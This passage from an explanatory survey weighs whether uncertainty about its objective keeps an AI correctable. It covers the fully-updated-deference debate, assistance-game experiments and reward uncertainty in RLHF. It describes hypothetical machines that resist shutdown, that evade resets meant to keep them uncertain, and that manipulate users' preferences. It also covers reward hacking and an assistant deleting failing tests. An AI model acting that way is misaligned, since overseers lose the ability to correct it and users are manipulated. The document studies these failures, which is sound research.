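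Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the problem as a dispute between CHAI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, and MIRI, an AI safety institute associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Alexander's version, a machine is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, they point out that it can't be certain of the colour without them. It asks them for the colour, they tell it red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

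Alexander chose an outrageous objective on purpose, but argues that the same would happen if the learned objective differed from the true one by only 1 per cent, or 0.1 per cent.

Russell replies that a machine could be that sure about paperclips only if its designers had given every other objective a probability of zero. With a weak prior, it would ask permission, observe more and act cautiously. He is also unworried by a 0.1 per cent difference, because people who got at least 99.9 per cent of the utility that the true objective would have given them would probably still be far better off than without help.

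Alexander and Russell seem to be measuring different things. An objective might match people's own in 999 attributes out of 1,000, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that optimizing it could drive the missing attribute to its minimum. People could lose 0.1 per cent of their utility or nearly all of it, depending on what that attribute is.

Yudkowsky answers that a machine can stop exploring while it is still uncertain. It stops when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, and then maximizes the average of the objectives that remain possible. He thinks that under any learning rule people can state today, this average would be so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

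Russell and Yudkowsky come closer to agreement about the value of learning preferences. Russell compares the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where someone who writes an algorithm and proves it correct has done much more than push the problem up a level. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them. His only objection is that such a rule doesn't make shutdown any easier, because a machine whose rule leads to the wrong objective will pursue that objective and defend itself.

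Russell responds to the plan of resisting and learning by treating "keep observing" as an action that the machine can propose like any other. He sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, the machine can't be sure people will allow it, so it has a reason to ask. This answer works for a machine that treats people's objections as information about its plans, but the vanilla machine explains those objections away.

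Alexander does not take a side and suggests that the central question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. The ice-cream example suggests that it could, even if its designers never assigned the truth a probability of zero.

### Whether this counts against uncertainty

Ivan Vendrov, in a reply to the argument, doesn't think fully updated deference is a strong reason to reject uncertain objectives. He points out that the machine in Arbital's example gives no probability to what people really want, which supporters of the approach already agree would be fatal. If one of the three functions is instead the true one, the machine refuses to shut down because it expects to do better for people than they would do for themselves. If that expectation is correct, people would be wrong to shut it down. If it isn't, the machine has a false belief, and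 more capable machines should have fewer false beliefs.

Vendrov objects that developers may select machines more for what they can get done than for the accuracy of their beliefs, so a very capable machine might still have false ones. Extra capability also wouldn't fix a faulty prior or human model, because these determine what the machine counts as a mistake. For example, a cleverer vanilla machine with the same model of people might only find better explanations of why they kept asking for chocolate.

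Vendrov doesn't claim that uncertainty will make AI safe. He thinks critics should argue directly about whether designers can get the prior right and how much capability they would sacrifice to keep a machine's beliefs accurate.

In a comment on the reply, Paul Christiano describes what he thinks the two sides disagree about. Many researchers don't expect to get value learning exactly right, and hope they won't need to if machines accept correction. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't remove that need in the limit, because once the evidence runs out, the result depends on whether the learning procedure gives the right answer. That leaves room for optimism if the limit is far away, or if researchers can solve the other problems of value learning.

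Christiano understands from a conversation with Russell that Russell hopes cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that machines always have a good enough estimate of human values for their level of capability. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. But he doubts that uncertainty addresses the most extreme dangers. People obviously don't want to be murdered, so a machine that murdered everyone probably wouldn't do so because it was unsure what they wanted.

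Alex Turner raised a similar doubt in an otherwise admiring review of *Human Compatible*. Russell partly deals with the problem by asking designers to include the true objective among the candidates and to let the machine add features it didn't know about at first. Turner doesn't see what keeps such a machine correctable once it has worked out how a person would act in every situation. If the machine could infer the person's true preferences from that knowledge, losing the ability to correct it might not matter.

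Turner worries more about how many components designers would have to get right. They would even have to specify which part of the machine's model of the world is the person, before the machine has built that model. If they got this slightly wrong, the machine might learn the preferences of something that isn't a person. Turner finds a different design intuitively more robust. This machine would predict how highly someone would rate each possible action after long thought, and take the action with the highest predicted rating. He thinks prediction errors would almost certainly not turn it against people.

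### What a period of correction is worth

A machine whose fixed objective is the average of the uncertain machine's initial possible objectives has nothing to learn about its objective, so from the start it lacks the deference that the uncertain machine may later lose. That loss favours the fixed machine only if the uncertain one ends up with an objective worse than the original average. This can happen if, starting with even odds on vanilla and chocolate, the uncertain machine wrongly settles on vanilla and never serves chocolate, while the fixed machine might serve a scoop of each forever. When the evidence is sound, the uncertain machine ends up with a better objective, and people can correct it while it learns.

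The value of that period depends on how quickly people notice a flaw. Suppose one machine in ten has a flaw that will eventually cause a loss of 1,000, and people have a 1 per cent chance of spotting it each day. If a flawed machine accepts correction for its first d days, people find the flaw in time with probability 1 − 0.99^d.

| Days on which the machine accepts correction | Chance of finding the flaw in time | Average loss avoided per machine |
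|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed objective) | 0% | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 5 |
| 30 | 26% | 26 |
| 365 | 97% | 97 |

A month of deference therefore has some value, but a year has nearly four times as much. Deference also helps only if the flaw shows while the machine still defers, and if the flaw doesn't remove the reason to defer from the start, as Carey's sign error did. A machine that is wrong about what people want in the distant future could behave well for its first year without showing the flaw.

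According to *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, the amount that a machine still expects to learn falls to zero "pretty fast". If the machine has a finite number of candidate objectives, the total information it can expect to gain about them is at most the entropy of its prior. For 1,024 equally likely candidates, that is 10 bits, or ten perfectly informative yes-or-no answers. If a typical question yields a tenth of a bit, the machine expects to have nothing left to learn after roughly 100 questions.

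A machine will stay cautious longer about decisions with higher stakes. For example, it might stop asking about lunch within a week but keep asking about forests for years.

The machine could also shorten the period by asking all 100 questions on its first morning, or by reading what people have written and watching how they live. It could do all of this without obeying anyone. It could also treat an attempted shutdown as one more piece of evidence and carry on, which is the last option in Arbital's example. But people who have lost control of a machine may stop answering its questions or start misleading it, so a machine that needs their cooperation has some reason to accept shutdown. That reason gets weaker as the machine finds other sources of evidence.

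Even during this period, people can't correct everything. The commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes the gain over a fixed objective as a single level of corrigibility, because people can change the machine's beliefs about its objective but not the rules it uses to form them. Arbital argues that the machine would resist changes to its prior for the same reason that a fixed-objective machine resists changes to its objective.

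### Keeping the uncertainty from running out

A very broad prior is more likely to include the truth. Vendrov mentions the broadest option, a prior that gives some probability to every computer program, but notes that reasoning with it might be hopelessly impractical. Skalse and Abate's results suggest that such a broad prior could also make small errors in the human model more harmful.

Giving the machine more candidate objectives also prolongs its learning only slightly. Doubling the number of equally likely candidates adds one bit to what it can learn, or about ten more questions if each answer yields a tenth of a bit. If several candidates explain behaviour equally well, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the machine will stop learning before it can tell them apart and will act on their average.

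A machine could instead watch for signs that all its candidates are wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes robots that check how well their hypotheses explain what a person does and flag whatever they can't explain, instead of dismissing it as random error. This would help when an order makes no sense under any candidate, but it wouldn't help the vanilla machine, which has an explanation for every protest.

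Designers could also have the machine assume that people's wishes change. Suppose the vanilla machine assigns a 1 per cent chance each day to the person's favourite flavour switching. After a month without ice cream, its confidence in vanilla falls from near certainty to 77 per cent. One request for chocolate then makes it about 82 per cent sure of chocolate, even though it still allows for the possibility that some vanilla lovers are pretending. The drawback is that the machine repeatedly asks people about their tastes even if those tastes never change.

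The assumption is realistic, at least for some wishes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that moral preferences may shift over time and that a single round of questions can't reveal whether they do. But wishes that change can be influenced. The guarantees that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give cover changing wishes only if the whole sequence is fixed before the first round. They prove that learning has fundamental limits when wishes can respond to earlier rounds.

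*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a machine could gain from that influence. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores 100. Over ten steps, a machine that judges each step by Bob's wishes at the time would score 800 by converting him. A machine that judged every step by a person's original wishes would leave Bob alone, but it would also keep showing conspiracy theories to someone who started out believing in them and might otherwise have stopped.

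Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so risk-averse that the machine may do nothing in many situations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that a test that only checks whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied can't distinguish a system that respects what people want from one that has shaped it.

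The most direct remedy is a rule that stops the machine from becoming too sure of its objective. Arbital considers a machine that believes no observation could tell it whether U₂ or U₃ is correct. If people's behaviour depends on which one is correct, this belief is false, because the machine could learn from watching them. If their behaviour doesn't depend on it, the machine gains nothing by deferring to them.

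A useful floor must still let evidence change the machine's beliefs. For example, designers could raise every candidate's probability to at least 1 per cent before each new decision. The vanilla machine would then start at 99 to 1 in favour of vanilla, and two requests for chocolate would raise the probability of chocolate to 78 per cent, as long as the machine treated them as separate choices. But the floor also limits how much the machine can learn. With 50 candidates, none could start a decision above 51 per cent, and with 100, all of them would be equally likely at the start of every decision.

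The machine also has a reason to remove the floor on its uncertainty, because each reset discards what it regards as good evidence. It might act before the next reset, or store its conclusions somewhere the reset couldn't reach. Designers could avoid this conflict by making the machine believe that people's wishes change often enough to justify the doubt. But they would also have to stop it from learning how often wishes actually change, or it would notice that someone had liked the same flavour for years and become certain again.

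## Comparisons in trained systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from theorems, worked examples and small simulations. A matched comparison in trained systems would require two assistants that share the same data, network and design errors, with only one uncertain about its objective. Recent studies mostly compare an uncertain assistant with something other than such a counterpart, so it is hard to tell how much the uncertainty contributes.

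### Building a house the assistant can't see

*AssistanceZero* trains an assistant in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each of the 1,100 positions in the building area can hold any of ten kinds of block (counting air), and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

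Both players gain 1 whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 for each mistake. An assistant that looks only one step ahead should therefore place a block only if it is more than 50 per cent sure the block belongs there. The assistant can't ask questions and has no off switch, so the game mainly tests whether it can treat the other player's behaviour as evidence of the goal.

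The algorithm extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant knows neither the house nor what the person will do next, so a neural network predicts both from everything that has happened so far. For each position, it gives a probability for every kind of block. The assistant then simulates possible futures. At each simulated step, it:

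1. picks an action that looks worth exploring;
2. draws an action for the person from the network's predictions;
3. updates its prediction of the house in the light of that action;
4. scores the step by averaging the reward over the houses it still considers possible.

The update lets the assistant account in its search for what it will learn by watching the person for longer, instead of planning as if its current average were certain.

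The researchers first compared this with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, using a simulated person who imitated real players. PPO's assistant built at most 7 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero's built 27 per cent. Both assistants were uncertain about the goal, so this result compares two learning algorithms and doesn't measure the benefit of uncertainty. (The best PPO assistant earned reward only for its own actions. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting.)

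They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants whose training was modelled on how companies train language models. The first learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line. The second started from that predictor and learned to copy an expert human helper. The table shows the results with a more realistic simulated person.

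| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Neither baseline has a fixed objective in the relevant sense, because both imitate people instead of maximizing a reward. The copying assistant also learned from only nine recorded games with the expert. The researchers left out full RLHF because people would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was better than moving up.

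A matched fixed assistant would be certain that the person wanted the average house in the training data. It would place a block wherever more than half of those houses had the same block, and if the person knocked that block out, it would put it back. AssistanceZero responded much better to correction. When it had built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. A fixed assistant might still have built part of the 26 per cent, since some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, require little knowledge of the house.

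The researchers came closest to removing the assistant's ability to learn by testing a version without memory. It could still see the blocks in place and who had last changed each one, but not the full sequence of the person's actions. Its share of the building fell from about 25 per cent to about zero. This suggests the sequence is valuable evidence, though removing the memory may also have damaged the network in other ways.

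Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with the copying assistant, and with an expert human helper. For helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the copying assistant 1.7, and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

The assistants' performance also depended heavily on the human model used in training. The researchers trained assistants with eight different simulated people. Two of these had learned to build as efficiently as possible, one with some noise, which made it approximately noisily rational. Both predicted real players' actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants were trained with simulated people that combined imitation of real players with planning.

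### Reading a move as a message

The task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is much smaller. A person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, and only the person knows which one. They have already stacked two blocks. The short shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block is worth −1.

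Suppose the person places a block at the side. A literal robot assumes that people think only about building. Someone who wants the short shape has to place the block there, but someone who wants the tall shape could just as well have started on top. The move is therefore twice as likely from a person who wants the short shape, and if the robot's prior for that shape was b, its posterior is

2b / (1 + b)

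If b is below one third, the posterior stays below one half. The robot then puts the last block on top and builds the tall shape. The person can't prevent this, because if they start on top, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the tall shape.

A pragmatic robot assumes that the person chooses moves partly to tell it something. If the person places a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the short shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed the block on top to avoid confusion. If the person is perfectly rational, this robot becomes certain after one move, whatever its prior.

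The paper compares these two robots, both of which infer the goal. Adding a fixed robot that is certain of the mean objective gives the following results when the person wants the short shape:

| Prior for the short shape | Fixed robot | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Wrong shape | Wrong shape | Right shape |
| 40% | Wrong shape | Right shape | Right shape |
| 60% | Right shape | Right shape | Right shape |

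With a prior of 20 per cent, uncertainty gives the literal robot no advantage over the fixed one. The pragmatic robot's success depends on people choosing their moves to signal which shape they want. If 20 per cent of people want the short shape, and the rest want the tall one but pick their first move at random, the pragmatic robot will misread half of the second group. It will average 1.2 points, while the other two robots will average 1.6.

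The paper responds to such worries by arguing that a pragmatic robot reacts more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That seems fair for people who learn the code, since they can always get the shape they want. But the evidence consists of calculations for this one task, with no trained system or human participants.

### Guarantees for repeated games

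Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) compare an assistant with the best pair of strategies that a person and an assistant could have followed throughout the game. They define regret as about 63 per cent of that pair's total reward minus the reward the players received. They use 63 per cent because they prove that no efficient method can guarantee more.

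With these algorithms, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, average regret per round falls to 10 per cent after 10,000 rounds and to 1 per cent after 100 million. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions translate into strategies for the assistant, total regret grows only as T^(1/2), and the average falls to 1 per cent after 10,000 rounds.

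The person also has to follow an algorithm that works out a joint plan from their past preferences and changes the plan only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. Real people are unlikely to behave this way without help.

These guarantees also don't establish that the learning assistant beats a fixed one. In a repeated version of the office task, leaving aside the person's own items, the best pair of strategies would average about 68 per round. The guaranteed 63 per cent of that is about 43, which is less than the 50 a fixed machine gets by always making the mixed batch. The learning assistant may do far better than its guarantee.

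### Training a language model on a learned reward

In standard RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers. They then stop updating the reward model and train the language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × D

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the language model has moved from its starting version, and β sets the weight on that movement. During this stage, the language model optimizes a fixed objective, though the developers learned it from people. The second term already adds some conservatism because it penalizes departures from the model's earlier behaviour.

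The usual failure is reward hacking, in which the language model gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tried to reduce it by training several reward models and lowering the reward when they disagreed. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare the three rules that Coste's group used to combine the scores. An invented example with four reward models shows the difference:

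| Answer | Four scores | Average | Lowest score | Average − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7 | 1 | 5.4 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging favours answer A, while the other two rules favour answer B. A single reward model that gave the average scores would also favour A, so averaging only produces another fixed objective, though perhaps a more accurate one. The average is therefore the matched baseline for the other two rules, which use the same scores and add caution. An experiment that compares a penalized group of reward models with a single reward model changes both the average and the caution.

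Hahami and colleagues show that the variance penalty doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. They derive it by assuming an adversary that can make the true reward worse than the reward models suggest, but is penalized for departing from their scores. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the language model should treat the reward as μ − σ²/2β. They also consider a common Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty, which has no adversary and gives μ + σ²/2β, so variance raises the reward instead of lowering it.

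If an answer's reward has a mean of 7 and a variance of 4, and β is 2, its effective reward is 6 with the adversary and 8 without. A model that maximized expected reward would use 7. The same uncertainty can therefore lower an answer's effective reward, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the decision rule. Like the Lavaland robot, a language model trained with the penalty is both uncertain and cautious.

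The penalty can also be hard to set. With only five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent of its true value. A large penalty can push the result below every individual score. For example, multiplying answer A's variance by 0.5 instead of 0.1 would lower the answer's score to −1, although none of the four reward models scored it below 1.

### Errors that all the reward models share

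Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that using groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but could not correct the errors the models shared. For example, if every model in a group scores long answers too highly, they will all give a long, wrong answer a high score, and a penalty for differences between their scores will have no effect.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain this mathematically. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average score is

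σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the correlation ρ between reward models' errors is 0.5, ten models reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones would, and a hundred reduce it less than two independent ones would. Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between models. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared part, because a shared error looks exactly like a real difference in quality.

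When all the reward models share an error, they are the trained-system version of an agent that is confidently wrong. To detect a shared error, developers need an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks answers to maths problems. Random errors in that measure can look like an error shared by all the reward models, but developers can solve this problem by using two measures with independent errors.

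### When caution works without an objective

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement. They had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, write up to 512 answers to each question, and used a reward model to choose one. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. When this network predicted the activity poorly, they treated the answer as unfamiliar and lowered its score.

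The table shows the percentage of correct choices among 512 answers.

| Test | Reward model only | Both | Familiarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The comparison is nearly matched. The baseline is a fixed reward model, and all three methods choose among answers from the same language model, though the second network learned from some extra answers. The result favours the view that caution produces the safety, because choosing by familiarity alone beat the combined method on two of the three tests without estimating which answers are good.

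Some of the improvement may come from formatting. Of 1,000 answers to one question, the one the reward model scored highest was wrong and didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. The penalty also can't reward an answer for being unusually good. On GSM8K, where the reward model was more reliable, adding its scores improved results slightly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6 per cent less reward hacking in simulated decision and control tasks. The agent discounts rewards when its value estimates disagree or when human raters do. The nine baselines include quite different learning algorithms, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

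### Using uncertainty to choose questions

Researchers can also use a reward model's uncertainty to choose what to ask people. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tests this at Google DeepMind with Gemma, a nine-billion-parameter language model. This work comes closest to a matched comparison in a large trained system.

In both of the relevant methods, the language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the system asks which of two is better. One method picks the two at random. The other uses 100 small networks that each estimate the reward, and picks the pair whose ranking they disagree about most. After every batch of 64 comparisons, both methods update the reward model and train the language model on a single best estimate of the reward, with no penalty for uncertainty.

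For example, one prompt was a question about whether a comment expressed positive or negative sentiment. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would reveal almost nothing, so the second method used "positive" and "Neutral" instead. An uncertain agent asks questions for a similar reason, but this method selects pairs by disagreement and doesn't calculate how much an answer would improve the language model's behaviour.

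Asghari and colleagues report large gains both from continual updating and from choosing questions this way. The second method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what standard RLHF achieved with 200,000. That tenfold reduction includes the benefit of continual updating, so it overstates what the uncertainty contributed. They also extrapolate from their results to predict a thousandfold reduction with a million choices.

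An earlier study by Gleave and Irving found that choosing questions by disagreement worked no better than choosing at random, so the benefit seems to depend on the method. The DeepMind experiment used a larger language model to simulate people's choices, and measured how often this simulator preferred the new answers to the old ones. The experiment didn't test whether the trained model accepted correction or avoided irreversible actions. The uncertainty is in the training system, and the language model doesn't use the 100 networks to decide what to do once training ends.

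### Written guidance about what people intend

Leading developers also describe in ordinary language how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution.

The Model Spec asks models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording.

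Treating an instruction as evidence of what a person wants is close to Russell's idea. If a programmer tells an assistant to make all the tests pass, the assistant could follow the instruction literally by deleting the failing tests, but the programmer probably wouldn't want that. An assistant that looks for what the programmer intended would fix the code.

However, this guidance doesn't specify a set of candidate objectives, a prior or a rule for updating it. An assistant could follow it by guessing the most likely intention and then treating that guess as certain. If developers train the assistant with a fixed reward model that scores how well it follows the guidance, they are again optimizing a fixed objective, including any errors in the reward model.

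A trained network might still represent several possible intentions and weigh them, even if no one programmed it to. Behavioural tests can help determine whether it does. For example, the test for REVOIR checked whether the model adjusted when the value of asking changed.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out old files, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the user still needs them. Deleting unwanted files is worth 1, permanently deleting needed ones is worth −100, and asking first subtracts 0.5. Deleting at once is worth −4.05 on average and asking is worth 0.45, so an uncertain assistant should ask. If the user could easily restore the files, and a mistake were therefore worth only −1, deleting at once would be worth 0.9 and the assistant should delete them without asking.

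An assistant that acted only on the most likely intention would delete the files in both cases. One with a rule to ask before any permanent deletion would pass this test without being uncertain about anything. A tester could distinguish it from an uncertain assistant by having the user say beforehand that they have checked every file and need none of them. The uncertain assistant should then delete the files without asking, while the rule-following one would still ask.

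*AssistanceZero* outlines a more direct way to train this behaviour. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over several turns, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a matched comparison, developers could train a second assistant with the same simulated users and judge, but make it treat its first guess about the task as certain. Any errors by the judge would affect the training of both assistants, and the simulated users would have to resemble real people for the results to apply outside the simulation.
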